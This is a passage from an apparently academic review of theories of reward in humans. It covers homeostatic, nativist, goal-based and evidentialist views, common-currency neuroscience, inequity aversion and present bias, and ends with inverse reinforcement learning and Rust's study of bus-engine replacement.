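Keramati and Gutkin also prove that an animal that maximises discounted reward, so defined, keeps its body as close as possible to the set points over time. Each reward is the difference between one drive and the next, so for steps of equal length the discounted sum of rewards comes to

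D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal can't change D₀, the drive it starts with, so it gets the most reward by keeping the later drives small. If γ were 1, only the drives at the start and end would matter, and an animal that starved for a week and then ate its fill would get as much reward as one that ate every day. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals need to discount. The argument works for any γ below 1, though, so it gives no reason to prefer Ana's 0.9 to her 0.5.

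Earlier theories of this kind lost support in the mid-twentieth century, partly because animals will work for saccharin, which has no calories, and often won't work for food delivered straight into the bloodstream. Keramati and Gutkin reply that the brain estimates what food will do from its taste and smell, and computes reward from that estimate. They cite an experiment in which thirsty animals learnt to peck a green key for water. The key then stopped working, and a new yellow key delivered water into the mouths of one group and directly into the stomachs of the other. Only the first group learnt to peck the yellow key. When the experimenters gave water by both routes at once, the animals stopped once they had received enough in total, so water in the stomach relieved their thirst even though it did not reward the action that brought it. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium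 Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the theory to dopamine, whose response to the taste of salt depends on whether the body needs sodium.

Ana's exam doesn't correspond to any bodily set point. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people also acquire set points for things like financial security, moral worth and professional status. Someone who has decided to become a lawyer finds progress towards that goal rewarding, much as a thirsty person finds drinking rewarding. In an experiment meant to test this, participants stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants and were paid according to how many they had of the scarcer animal. They tended to choose the animal they were short of, and activity in the medial prefrontal cortex tracked how far each choice reduced the imbalance. The choices are weak evidence for set points, because anyone who only wanted money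 would also have kept the numbers even. The brain activity is more suggestive, since it didn't depend on the overall payoff.

### Three answers

In the standard model, reward is both the input that trains the learner's estimates and what the learner is ultimately trying to get. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) argues that it is hard to find anything in a human being that plays both roles, and he distinguishes three views of what reward might be.

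*Nativism* identifies reward with innate signals triggered by food, sex and bodily harm. Everything else, such as money or an exam result, has value only because it predicts these signals. This view fits TD learning well because the signals are simple and stable.

On the *goal-based view*, reward is progress towards goals that people have acquired. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, define reward as a signal of how well someone is doing at their current goal. Of two skiers on the same slope, one may find it rewarding to reach her friends and the other to finish a slalom quickly. Runners' satisfaction with a marathon depends on the time they were aiming for. *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (2025) describes how people might work out whether an outcome is rewarding. At first they keep the goal in mind and check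 each outcome against it, which is inefficient. If they pursue similar goals for long enough, they find a shorter rule, such as that all the goal images are purple. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, propose that goals also determine which situations a person treats as different. If you only want to reach the park, all the routes there are equivalent, but if you also want coffee, the routes that pass a café form a separate group.

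De Font-Reaulx defends *evidentialism*, the view that reward signals are evidence about a separate quantity he calls basic value. He compares them to the retinal signals the brain uses to estimate how far away something is. Here "reward signal" means the input r, not the prediction error that dopamine neurons seem to carry.

The three views give different explanations of Ana's 8 for passing the exam. For a nativist, passing is worth 8 because it leads to a salary, and so to food and safety. On the goal-based view, it is worth 8 because she has made passing her goal. An evidentialist would say that 8 is her estimate of the basic value of passing, perhaps based on how she felt after earlier exams.

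### Are friendship and science only means?

One objection to nativism is that it implies Ana ultimately values her friend only for the food, sex or safety he brings. De Font-Reaulx notes that philosophers have long raised the same objection to the theory that people seek only pleasure. A nativist can reply with a longer list of innate rewards. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) reviews evidence that very young children in every culture studied seek closeness and shared attention, and are curious even when this brings no other benefit. Ana's 4 for company may therefore be as innate as her 1 for food. But no plausible list will include solving the Goldbach conjecture, which a mathematician might spend years trying to do.

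Rigoli also argues from an experiment that animals can acquire new rewards. Parkinson and colleagues taught rats that a cue predicted sugar water, then made the sugar water unattractive by pairing it with a drug that causes sickness. The rats still pressed a lever to see the cue. If they had wanted the cue only as a step towards the sugar water, they should have stopped, so Rigoli concludes that the cue had become a reward in itself. But TD learning could also explain this. A TD learner stores a value for the cue, and making the sugar water unattractive doesn't change that value until the learner sees the cue lead to a worse result than before. Researchers could test between the two explanations by showing the rats the cue many times with nothing after it, since the cue should lose its appeal only if that appeal came from a stored value.

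The goal-based view accounts for the mathematician, who wants a proof for its own sake. But it puts a proof and a mouthful of sugar in the same category, although pursuing a proof takes years of reflection and sugar affects a newborn.

According to de Font-Reaulx, all motivation aims at basic value, which he defines as whatever quantity moves a person in proportion to its size. Nothing in the world need correspond to this quantity. He imagines Kurt, who does everything for the sake of holiness, and we can explain what Kurt does even if nothing is holy. De Font-Reaulx relies on this definition to answer the objection that Ana's friend is now merely a source of basic value. Basic value, so defined, is not a further good that Ana could get from her friend and then enjoy without him. But the definition also makes the claim weaker, because "she aims at basic value" then means little more than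 that she pursues things in proportion to how worthwhile she takes them to be.

### Stimulating one's own reward signal

Rats with electrodes in certain dopamine pathways will press a bar to stimulate themselves, and Schultz and colleagues note that the rats often prefer this to food and sex. Philosophers and AI researchers call such behaviour *wireheading*. If Ana wants the signal itself, the best life for her would be spent pressing such a bar. De Font-Reaulx objects that people regard similar behaviour, such as compulsive phone scrolling, as a disorder, and can resist it when they think about it.

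Nativists have a partial defence. A TD learner pursues only what it has already found rewarding, so Ana's reluctance before she has ever pressed the bar is weak evidence against nativism. Once the rats had tried the bar, they behaved much as nativism predicts. Nativists have more trouble explaining why someone who understands exactly what the bar would do still doesn't want it.

On the goal-based view, Ana has a simple reason to refuse, because pressing the bar won't get her through the exam. However, she might still be able to cheat by adopting goals so easy that she always meets them.

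According to evidentialism, the electrode produces misleading evidence, like an optical illusion. Once Ana knows where the signal comes from, she should stop taking it as a sign that anything good has happened. In the formal version of the theory, an unknown parameter θ determines the basic value of every step, and each reward signal is an observation that helps the learner estimate θ. De Font-Reaulx shows that ordinary TD learning still reaches the right values if the signals equal basic value on average. Signals from an electrode don't meet this condition, and neither do signals from sugar if healthy eating is what has basic value. Keramati and Gutkin's explanation of saccharin has the same structure, since a sweet taste is normally a sign of calories but saccharin has none.

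Many people who are addicted to a drug know exactly what it does and take it anyway, partly because drugs can make people want something without liking it. An evidentialist can reply that some optical illusions also persist after we know about them. But if the knowledge makes no difference to behaviour, evidentialism and nativism predict the same thing. De Font-Reaulx's own example is a doughnut that he wants less after reading that it contains 600 calories, but a nativist would say that he now expects it to harm him. A better test would be to tell people only that something had artificially strengthened their reward signal, and see whether they wanted the thing less.

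### Where goals come from

Nativism has the simplest account of the origin of goals, on which evolution supplied the rewards and learning explains the rest. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* points out that homeostatic theories also rely on evolution to explain the set points, and argues that a full theory of goals must include a theory of the evolutionary process that produced them. That seems too demanding. We can explain why Ana eats by saying that she is hungry, without explaining how hunger evolved.

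The goal-based view leads to a regress. If Ana learnt to want a medical career, something must have counted as success while she was learning. If that was another goal, we can ask where it came from. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that goals may grow out of bodily needs through chains of means and ends, but they admit that nobody knows how people compute them and suspect that the process is partly arbitrary. Molinaro and Collins accept that their theory is somewhat circular, and think this may be realistic. Success at a goal makes people value it more and choose it again, which could explain lasting interests as well as some addictions. This feedback explains the persistence of goals better than their origin. Haas (2023), in *The Evaluative Mind*, treats innate signals and acquired set points as complementary. This gives the chain a starting point but leaves the later steps unexplained.

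According to evidentialists, people never acquire new ultimate aims. When Ana comes to want a medical career, she has raised her estimate of its basic value, just as she might revise her estimate of how far away a tree is. This ends the regress, but only by assuming a fixed target, and we can then ask what fixed it. If the answer is evolution, evidentialism explains the origin of goals in the same way as nativism, but it adds an account of how Ana can be mistaken about what she ultimately wants. Of the views considered, evidentialism best handles the three problems together, but it is the hardest to test because we can detect basic value only through the motives it is supposed to explain.

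### Choosing goals by expected surprise

Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes a rule by which people might choose their goals. In his simplest model, reaching the chosen goal g brings a reward of 1 and everything else brings 0. The person picks the goal with the highest *expected prediction error*:

U_g(s) = E[ δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + … ] = V_g(s) − V̂_g(s)

The sum simplifies because each later estimate appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. V_g(s) is the value she would really achieve by pursuing the goal, and V̂_g(s) is her current estimate of it. This estimate has to stay fixed, or change only slowly, while she adds up the errors.

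Suppose Ana is deciding what to play on the piano. She has played one tune for years, and its real and estimated values are both 0.9, so its expected prediction error is 0. The expected prediction error is also 0 for a concerto far beyond her ability, because she expects to fail and would fail. A new song has a real value of 0.6, but she estimates only 0.2, so its expected prediction error is 0.4. This is the highest of the three, so she chooses the new song. As she masters it, her estimate approaches its real value and she moves on to something else.

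Gershman uses the rule to explain several findings. People, including children as young as four, prefer tasks at which they are improving. In one experiment, most children told to fetch a pencil took one within easy reach, but children invited to make a game of it preferred pencils they had to jump for. In a gambling task, people's moment-to-moment happiness depended strongly on recent prediction errors. People also prefer payments that rise over time, even when the total is lower.

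Some of the other evidence is less convincing. People at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder, often avoid genetic testing. Gershman's explanation is that they are too optimistic, so they can expect the result to disappoint them. Pigeons will give up half their food for a light that tells them early whether food is coming, which he attributes to their being too pessimistic. Both explanations may be right, but unless researchers measure the optimism or pessimism separately, the theory could fit either result.

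The rule also seems to require Ana to foresee her own surprises. If she can tell that the new song will go better than she expects, she should already have raised her estimate. She might get round this by noticing that she has been improving quickly and assuming that she will continue to. The simple model also makes every goal worth 1 when she reaches it, so it can explain why Ana prefers a learnable song to an impossible one, but not why passing her exam matters more to her than learning the song. Gershman accepts that many goals are arbitrary and mentions a man who set a world record by visiting 46,495 pubs.

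His rule blocks the cheating that was a problem for the goal-based view. If Ana persuaded herself that every situation was wonderful, she would soon expect it, and her prediction errors would fall to zero. But if dopamine carries δ and she values δ itself, an electrode that produced dopamine directly could still give her a pleasant surprise every time she pressed the bar. The formula rules this out only on the assumption that all her errors come from real rewards and estimates.

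Gershman also considers a mixture of value and expected prediction error, αV_g + (1 − α)U_g, where α is between 0 and 1. With α above 0, Ana still prefers better outcomes when she has nothing left to learn. He leaves open whether the theory can predict which goals people choose, for future experiments to test.

### Goals taken from other people

People get many of their goals from one another. Molinaro and Collins review research on *goal contagion*, in which someone sees another person pursuing a goal and adopts it. Belonging to the same group is often enough for this to happen, even if the group is defined by something as trivial as T-shirt colour. People more readily adopt goals from those whose preferences resemble their own. To adopt a goal, they have to work out what the other person is trying to do. When that is hard to tell, they often copy the person's movements instead.

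Rigoli asks when this changes what people want for its own sake. Suppose Ana's older cousin is studying medicine. Ana might learn from her that doctors are well paid, which gives her a new means to something she already wanted. She might also see that some part of her cousin's life leads to good experiences, and come to value that part in itself. Rigoli calls this *vicarious conditioned reinforcement*, a second-hand version of what happened to the rats with the cue. Or she might simply start wanting what her cousin wants, which he calls *imitative incentive learning*. He suggests that this ability evolved because it helps people learn from others and cooperate.

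It is difficult to show that anyone has acquired a new end in this way. If Ana stopped wanting to be a doctor on hearing that the pay was poor, we could conclude that medicine had been a means. If she still wanted it, she might be hoping for her cousin's approval, and a nativist could count approval among the innate rewards. Rigoli raises a similar doubt about laboratory experiments, where a participant who carefully follows the instructions may only want to impress the experimenter. The best evidence would be a goal that someone still pursues when it no longer brings practical benefits or anyone's approval.

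Borrowing might also explain how some goals begin. Ana's cousin may have chosen medicine to earn a living, but her reasons are harder to see than her long hours of study. If Ana copies the goal without the reasons, she pursues medicine for its own sake, although it was a means for her cousin.

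## Do bodily, social and long-term goals share one scale?

The model values Ana's evening with her friend at 5, adding 1 for the food and 4 for the company, and compares that with what she would gain by passing her exam. The addition and the comparison make sense only if food, company and exam results can be measured in the same unit. Many neuroscientists think the brain has such a unit, which they call a *common currency*. If they are wrong, a single reward function might still predict many of Ana's choices, but it would misdescribe how she makes them.

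### The case for a common currency

People choose between very different things all the time, and it is hard to see how they could do so without a shared scale. Sripada (2026) calls this the "How else?" argument in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*. Suppose Ana cares about ten kinds of goods. Without a common currency, she would need a separate trade-off for each of the 45 pairs, and if one good got worse, she would have to correct nine of them. With a common currency, she would need ten values and would have to correct only one.

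By Sripada's definition, a common currency must carry information about how much better one option is than another, and an option's position on the scale must help cause the choice. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem guarantees only that a utility function can represent consistent preferences. Sripada's claim is about a mechanism, so it could be false even of someone whose choices are consistent.

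Much of the evidence for a single scale comes from brain imaging. In 2012, Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher drew on such findings to argue that the brain converts all options to one scale before choosing. *Mapping the Neural Basis of Neuroeconomics with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* describes an experiment by Chib and colleagues in which activity in one part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), low in the front of the brain, tracked how much people valued money, snacks and trinkets. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, which argues against a single scale, accepts that much the same areas respond to pleasant smells, attractive faces and beautiful scenery. In one study, activity there tracked the rate at which people traded money for attractive faces.

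However, imaging measures the combined activity of many neurons, so a region that responds to both food and faces may contain separate neurons for each. Researchers have therefore recorded from single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC), just above the eyes, while monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices. If a monkey is indifferent between one drop of juice A and three drops of juice B, a drop of A is worth three times as much to it as a drop of B. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa, 2022) describes three groups of neurons. Some track the value of one of the offers, some track the value of the chosen juice, and some track which juice is chosen. Their activity doesn't depend on whether a juice appears on the left or the right.

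Researchers passed small electric currents through the OFC to find out whether this activity affects choices. In *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* (2020), low currents raised the value of individual offers and so biased the monkeys' choices, while high currents made the choices more erratic. Ballesta and colleagues then tried even weaker currents. These had little effect during the first of two offers, but during the second, when the monkey could compare the two, they made its choices more erratic without changing the average exchange rate between the juices. The monkeys made no more errors than usual and responded just as fast, so they had probably not lost interest in the task.

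This is good evidence that the OFC helps monkeys compare juices, but the evidence from rodents is mixed. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues switched off the medial OFC in rats and found no effect on their choices between goods (*Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, 2018). They had earlier found the same for the lateral OFC. In another experiment, however, mice without a working OFC chose more erratically and fell back on habits such as repeating their last choice.

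Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo (2026), in *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom*, found neurons whose responses to the amount of a juice reward and to its probability became equal at the point where the monkey was indifferent. These neurons seem to combine amount and probability into one quantity. But an amount of juice and a chance of juice are much more alike than the friend and the exam in Ana's choice.

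### Choosing without stored values

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, accept that the brain can work out values when it has to, but doubt that it normally does. They point out that someone choosing between an orange and a car may only need to know whether she is thirsty or has to get somewhere. When the options are more alike, people can use a *heuristic*, a simple rule that ignores some of the information. For example, someone looking for a flat might take the cheaper one if the difference in rent is large, and consider location only if it isn't, without ever working out an overall value for each flat.

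Hayden and Niv also argue that much of the neural evidence has other explanations. In an early experiment, OFC neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Such neurons may encode the result of a comparison rather than the values being compared. Valuable things also attract attention and make animals move more vigorously, so a neuron that tracks attention or vigour will appear to track value. However, *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* cites OFC neurons that respond to an offer in the same way whatever the alternative. Hayden and Niv acknowledge such results but think that in most findings the response depends on the alternative. They propose a stricter test, in which two offers of 0.1 ml of juice, shown together for the first time, should produce the same response as one offer of 0.2 ml.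 When they wrote, they knew of nobody who had tried it.

Perkins and Rich (2025), in *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, tested directly whether the orbitofrontal cortex adds up the features of an option. Two monkeys chose between drinks that differed in sweetness and in the probability of getting them. Two coloured bars showed these features for each drink, and a bar's colour determined whether taller meant better or worse. The monkeys made more mistakes when the two sweetness bars followed opposite rules and the two probability bars did too. They did as well as usual when the sweetness and probability bars for the same drink followed opposite rules, which should have made the two features harder to add up. This suggests that they were comparing sweetness with sweetness and probability with probability.

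The neurons showed a similar pattern. Perkins and Rich recorded from 322 neurons. At any moment, only about 10% tracked both features of the chosen drink, while 20 to 30% tracked a single feature. If a neuron fired more when the bar the monkey was looking at was better, it tended to fire less when the matching bar for the other drink was better.

Hayden (2025), in *Compare first, evaluate later*, argues that these results reverse the standard account, in which the brain values each option before comparing them. But both orders can lead to the same choice. Suppose Ana has two dinner invitations, one worth 3 for the food and 1 for the company, the other worth 1 for the food and 4 for the company. If she adds first, she gets 4 and 5, so she prefers the second dinner by 1. If she compares first, the second dinner is 2 worse on food and 3 better on company, so she again prefers it by 1. Either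 way, she needs food and company in the same unit to combine them. The monkeys must have done something similar, since a weighted sum of sweetness and probability described their choices well. Hayden acknowledges that nobody has yet identified how the brain does this.

Perkins and Rich leave open how animals choose between options with no features in common. They suggest that the brain may need overall values after all for such choices, and that the vmPFC is more likely than the OFC to hold them. Ana's choice between her friend and her exam is closer to this case than to a choice between two sweetened drinks.

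### Learning what to do without learning what it is worth

Hayden and Niv's alternative comes from reinforcement learning. Some algorithms learn a policy directly, by making actions more likely after good outcomes and less likely after bad ones. If four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, such a learner may end up always taking the third. Its tendencies to take the four actions are then 0, 0, 1 and 0, which don't show that the fourth action is as good as the third or that the second is better than the first.

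People sometimes choose as if they had learnt in this way. In an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues, participants learnt which of two options won more often, and which of another two lost less often. Later they had to choose between the worse of the winning options and the better of the losing ones. They tended to choose the losing option, even though the other could never lose. They seem to have remembered which option was better in each pair rather than what each option was worth.

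Sripada replies that even a learner of this kind needs a currency while it is learning, because it decides how much to strengthen a tendency from the total reward that followed, which may include food, safety and much else. The reply is correct, but Hayden and Niv already grant that reinforcement learning models presuppose rewards on a common scale. The remaining dispute is whether the values are still available when someone chooses. This affects behaviour, because if the third action stops working, a learner that stored values switches to the fourth at once, whereas one that stored only tendencies has to start experimenting again.

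Sripada treats heuristics similarly, arguing that people learn from experience which rule is worth using in which situation, weighing its accuracy against the time and effort it takes. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths found that a model of this kind predicted people's choice of strategy better than simpler models did. Value then helps to explain why someone uses a rule, though Sripada accepts that the rule itself picks an option without assigning each one an overall value. This is a large concession, because if Ana decides by a rule she adopted years ago, we may not be able to predict what she will do tonight from the current values of seeing her friend and studying.

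He concedes less about *context effects*, in which an extra option changes how people choose between the original ones. Suppose an employer is equally likely to hire a candidate with a pleasant personality and one with a strong work ethic. Then a third candidate applies who closely resembles the pleasant one. In experiments on such choices, the newcomer draws support mainly from the similar candidate, so the two pleasant candidates might end up with 25% each while the hard-working one keeps 50%. If each candidate had a fixed value, with some randomness in the choice, the newcomer should draw equally from both.

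Critics take this as evidence against any common currency. Sripada answers with a model in which the employer's attention moves back and forth between personality and work ethic, and each candidate gains support whenever the feature in focus favours them. The two pleasant candidates gain support at the same moments, when personality is in focus, while only the hard worker gains support when work ethic is in focus. The model uses a common currency because it adds up this support on one scale, but a candidate's total depends on who else applied. People could therefore use a common currency when they choose without having a fixed reward function.

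### Fairness and other people's payoffs

Ana's 4 for company treats a social goal as one more good that she can consume. Many social concerns depend instead on what other people receive. In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a simple formula for *inequity aversion*, the dislike of unequal outcomes. If person i receives x_i and person j receives x_j, then i's utility is

U_i = x_i − α max(x_j − x_i, 0) − β max(x_i − x_j, 0)

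The weight α measures how much i minds having less than j (loosely, envy), and β measures how much i minds having more (guilt). Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is no larger than α and lies between 0 and 1, so nobody would throw money away just to reduce a lead over someone else. Both weights convert unfairness into an equivalent loss of money.

Economists often apply the formula to the *ultimatum game*. Suppose a stranger has 10 euros to divide with Ana and offers her 2. If she accepts, the stranger keeps 8, and if she rejects the offer, neither gets anything. A person who cared only about her own money would accept. But if Ana's envy weight is 1, accepting is worth 2 − 1 × (8 − 2) = −4 and rejecting is worth 0, so she rejects the offer. The smallest offer she would accept is one third of the total, about 3.33 euros. Even someone with a much larger envy weight would accept an equal split,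 because there is nothing to envy.

A reward-maximising model can therefore include concerns that at first seem like reasons not to maximise. However, the formula fails when people care how an outcome came about. Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher (2003) gave the proposer a choice of two offers, one of which was always 8 for the proposer and 2 for the responder. When the alternative was an equal split, 44% of responders rejected the 2, but only 9% did when the alternative was for the proposer to keep all 10. Accepting the 2 led to the same payoffs in both cases, so the formula gives −4 each time for a responder with an envy weight of 1. Responders seem to have punished greed, and offering 2 isn't greedy if the only alternative is to offer nothing.

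Local norms cause a different kind of failure. Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran ultimatum games in fifteen small-scale societies. Among the Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea, where accepting a large gift can put the recipient under an obligation, people often rejected offers of more than half. Fehr and Schmidt's model can't produce these rejections with any weights it allows. An offer of 7 out of 10 is worth 7 − 4β to the responder, which is always more than 3 because β is less than 1, while rejecting the offer is worth 0.

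Economists have added terms for intentions and obligations to the reward function. With these terms, the reward depends on more than the final payoffs, for example on what the proposer could have offered instead. As with any reward function, the added terms are informative only if the same weights predict choices in new games.

Whether the brain weighs such concerns on the same scale as food or money is a separate question. *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation* compared 25 people who had vmPFC damage with two control groups, in a task where participants could exert effort to earn rewards for themselves or for someone else. The paper concludes that people need this region to be motivated to help others. This is stronger evidence than imaging can provide, because it shows what happens when the region is damaged. However, the brain might need the vmPFC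 for both social and selfish goals without using it to weigh one against the other.

### Now and later

With a constant γ, which economists call *exponential discounting*, Ana never changes her mind merely because time has passed. Many people do. To describe them, economists often use *quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, which David Laibson made popular in the 1990s. It adds a *present-bias factor*, written here as b, that applies equally to everything except the present:

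V = r₀ + b(γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …)

If b is 1, this is exponential discounting. Suppose b is 0.6 and γ is 1, so there is no further discounting, and someone can choose between a reward of 10 and a reward of 15 one day later.

| When the rewards come | Value of 10 | Value of 15, a day later | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today or tomorrow | 10 | 0.6 × 15 = 9 | 10 |
| In 30 or 31 days | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.6 × 15 = 9 | 15 |

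She is willing to wait the extra day a month from now, but not today. When day 30 arrives, the 10 is available immediately and she takes it, against her earlier preference. Economists call this a *preference reversal*, and exponential discounting can't produce it. An impatient person with a b of 1 and a γ of 0.6 per day would take the 10 today, and would also choose it a month ahead.

Doubt about being paid can also produce the pattern in the table. Someone who gives any promised payment a 0.6 chance of arriving would make the same two choices. Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger (2015) therefore studied work as well as money. They asked people to divide tedious tasks between two dates, and asked again when the first date arrived. They estimated a present-bias factor of about 0.9 for work and closer to 1 for money. The example uses 0.6, which is more extreme than either estimate,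 to make the arithmetic clear.

Suppose Ana's γ is 0.9 and her b is 0.6. On Monday, Friday's options all lie in the future, so b shrinks their values equally and she still prefers studying to seeing her friend, by 6.2 to 5. On Friday, studying is worth only −1 + 0.6 × 0.9 × 8 = 3.32, so she goes out. If she foresaw this on Monday and cancelled the visit, she would rest on Friday instead of studying, because resting is worth 4. On Monday, she considers resting worse than seeing her friend. She needs a commitment that deters her from both, such as promising to pay a classmate if she doesn't study. Any penalty worth more than 1.68 to her on Friday would be enough.

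An exponential discounter has no reason to restrict her own future choices, but some people want to. When Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin offered customers of a Philippine bank an account that locked up their savings until a date or target they had set, 28% opened one. Some may have wanted to keep the money from relatives rather than from themselves, so the 28% figure isn't a pure measure of present bias.

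Ana maximises something different on Monday than on Friday. Economists sometimes treat such a person as a series of selves playing a game against one another, in which today's self tries to predict or restrict what the next one does. The result can be an evening that neither Monday's self nor Friday's self would have picked from the full list, such as the one spent resting.

Reversals can also arise without present bias if people discount different goods at different rates. *Differences in Discounting Behavior and Brain Responses for Food and Money Reward* found that exponential discounting described the choices of 28 participants for both food and money, but that they discounted food more steeply. Suppose Ana's discount factor per period is 0.5 for food and 0.9 for money, and she can have a meal worth 10 or cash worth 8. If both are available now, she takes the meal. If both are one period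 away, the meal is worth 5 and the cash 7.2, so she plans to take the cash but switches to the meal when the time comes. The study was small and didn't test for such reversals, but if its finding holds generally, a model of Ana's choices would need more than one γ, even if she discounts each good exponentially.

### Several systems in one person

In 2004 Samuel McClure and colleagues found that several brain regions, including the ventral striatum, were more active when people could have money immediately, whereas parts of the prefrontal cortex responded regardless of the delay. They suggested that present bias arises from competition between an impatient system and a patient one. Three years later Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher found that activity in the supposedly impatient regions tracked how much each person valued payments up to six months away. This finding favours the view that people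 compare options on a single scale when they choose. It does not show that they maximise the same quantity over time, because the values on that scale may be biased towards the present.

Researchers widely agree that the brain also has systems that choose actions by different methods. One plans by predicting the consequences of each action, while others rely on stored values or on habit. If Ana's friend tells her that he will be at a different café this week, her planning system directs her to the new café, but her outdated habits still lead her to the old one. Both systems serve the goal of seeing him, so the conflict between them is consistent with her having one reward function.

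The brain still has to decide which system to follow, but it may not be able to compare their outputs directly. In Sripada's example, a planning system values option A at 12 and option B at 4, while a system that has learnt only a policy recommends B. He suggests that the brain instead compares how accurate, fast and effortful each system has been. Wouter Kool, Samuel Gershman and Fiery Cushman found evidence for this. People relied more on planning when accuracy earned them more, but not in a task where planning didn't improve their accuracy. *Multiple Decision-Making Systems and the Common Currency Hypothesis* nevertheless concludes that a single currency probably doesn't settle conflicts between systems, although some systems may use one internally.

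Sripada's proposal works best when the systems share an aim, because a record of accuracy requires a standard of success. He thinks people have such a standard. In 2025 he defended a model of people as reinforcement learners, and in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility* he adds that learning cannot change a reinforcement learner's reward function, since the function defines what counts as learning well. New attachments develop from that function. For example, someone may come to love a football team because he innately cares about the company of his father and friends. Sripada calls it an open empirical question whether people are built like this.

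Suppose bodily, social and long-term goals don't share one scale, and Ana has three systems with different aims. Her evening options now include studying in the library, where she would see some classmates.

| System | Ranks first | Ranks second | Ranks third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily | Rest | Friend | Study |
| Social | Friend | Study | Rest |
| Long-term | Study | Rest | Friend |

If each system scores the options and Ana adds up the scores with fixed weights, she has a single reward function, even if the systems rank the options differently. If she instead follows the majority, her preferences can be circular. Suppose two of the three systems rank resting above seeing her friend, two rank seeing her friend above studying, and two rank studying above resting. No utility function can represent the resulting preferences. This could happen in practice, since one heuristic Hayden and Niv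 describe is to choose the flat that is better on most counts.

The systems might also guide choice at different times. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* proposes that people compare options only in relation to their current goals, motives or condition, without any universal scale. When Ana is hungry she might compare evenings as meals, and before an exam she might compare them as preparation. A modeller can reproduce this with one reward function by including her hunger and the exam date in the state. This method doesn't work for present bias, because Ana ranks her options for Friday evening differently on Monday than on Friday, even though her hunger that evening and the exam date are the same in both rankings.

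## How can a reward function be inferred from what people do?

Even if the brain has no common scale, a modeller can look for a reward function that fits someone's behaviour. The table of Ana's evening listed her rewards, and the model derived her choice from them. Someone watching her sees only the choice and has to infer the rewards from it. Rucker, Watson and colleagues (2021), in *Human Apprenticeship Learning via Kernel-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state the usual form of this inverse problem, which is to find a reward function under which the observed policy yields at least as much reward as any other policy from every starting state.

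Suppose an observer knows everything in Ana's table except the reward for passing the exam, R, and sees her choose to study. With γ at 0.9, studying is worth −1 + 0.9R, which is more than the evening with her friend whenever R is above 6.67. An R of 7, 8 or 100 would fit her choice. If the other rewards were unknown too, a reward of zero for everything would also fit, because every policy would then be equally good. Every method of inference therefore needs a further principle for choosing among the reward functions that fit.

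Econometricians and computer scientists developed methods for inferring reward functions from behaviour largely independently. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the economic work, known as dynamic discrete choice, to the 1980s. The computer science work, known as inverse reinforcement learning, followed more than a decade later, although the engineer Rudolf Kalman had posed a version of the problem for control systems in 1964.

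### Harold Zurcher's buses

In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) studied the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who was in charge of maintaining the city buses in Madison, Wisconsin. Every month Zurcher had to decide, for each bus, whether to keep the engine or replace it at a cost of about $8,000. Replacing it would reduce later running costs and breakdowns. Rust had ten years of records for 104 buses, which gave him 8,156 monthly observations. He wanted to infer how Zurcher weighed these costs, including the loss of passengers' goodwill after a breakdown, which Rust couldn't observe directly.

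If mileage were all that mattered, the best policy would be to replace every engine at the same mileage, but Zurcher replaced engines at anything from 82,400 to 387,300 miles. To explain this variation, Rust assumed that Zurcher knew things that weren't in the records. For example, a driver might have told him that a bus was running smoothly, or all the service bays might have been full. The error term therefore stands for something "observed by the agent but not by the statistician". If Rust had instead added random errors to the rule, his model would have assumed both that Zurcher optimised and that he randomly failed to.

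Rust estimated the costs with one calculation inside another. His program starts with trial values for the cost of replacement and for how quickly running costs rise with mileage. The inner calculation finds the best policy for someone with those costs, and hence the probability of a replacement at each mileage. The outer calculation compares these probabilities with Zurcher's decisions, then adjusts the costs to make those decisions more probable. The program repeats both calculations until no adjustment improves the fit.

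Rust also compared a model in which Zurcher looked ahead, with a monthly discount factor of 0.9999, to a myopic model in which he ignored the future. The forward-looking model fitted better. Over all 104 buses, a difference this large would occur less than once in a thousand times if Zurcher were myopic. However, this figure assumes that the newer and older buses share the same parameters, which Rust's own test rejects. When he analysed the two groups separately, the evidence was weaker, with p-values of about 0.03 and 0.05. Ferrall (2023), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, corrected discrepancies in the data and found essentially the same p-values. The two models are hard to tell apart because the myopic one fits nearly as well when its running costs rise about 27 times as steeply with mileage.

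### Why both fields arrived at softmax

Rust's model and most inverse reinforcement learning use the same formula for the probability of choosing an action a:

P(a) = exp(Q(a)/σ) / Σ_b exp(Q(b)/σ)

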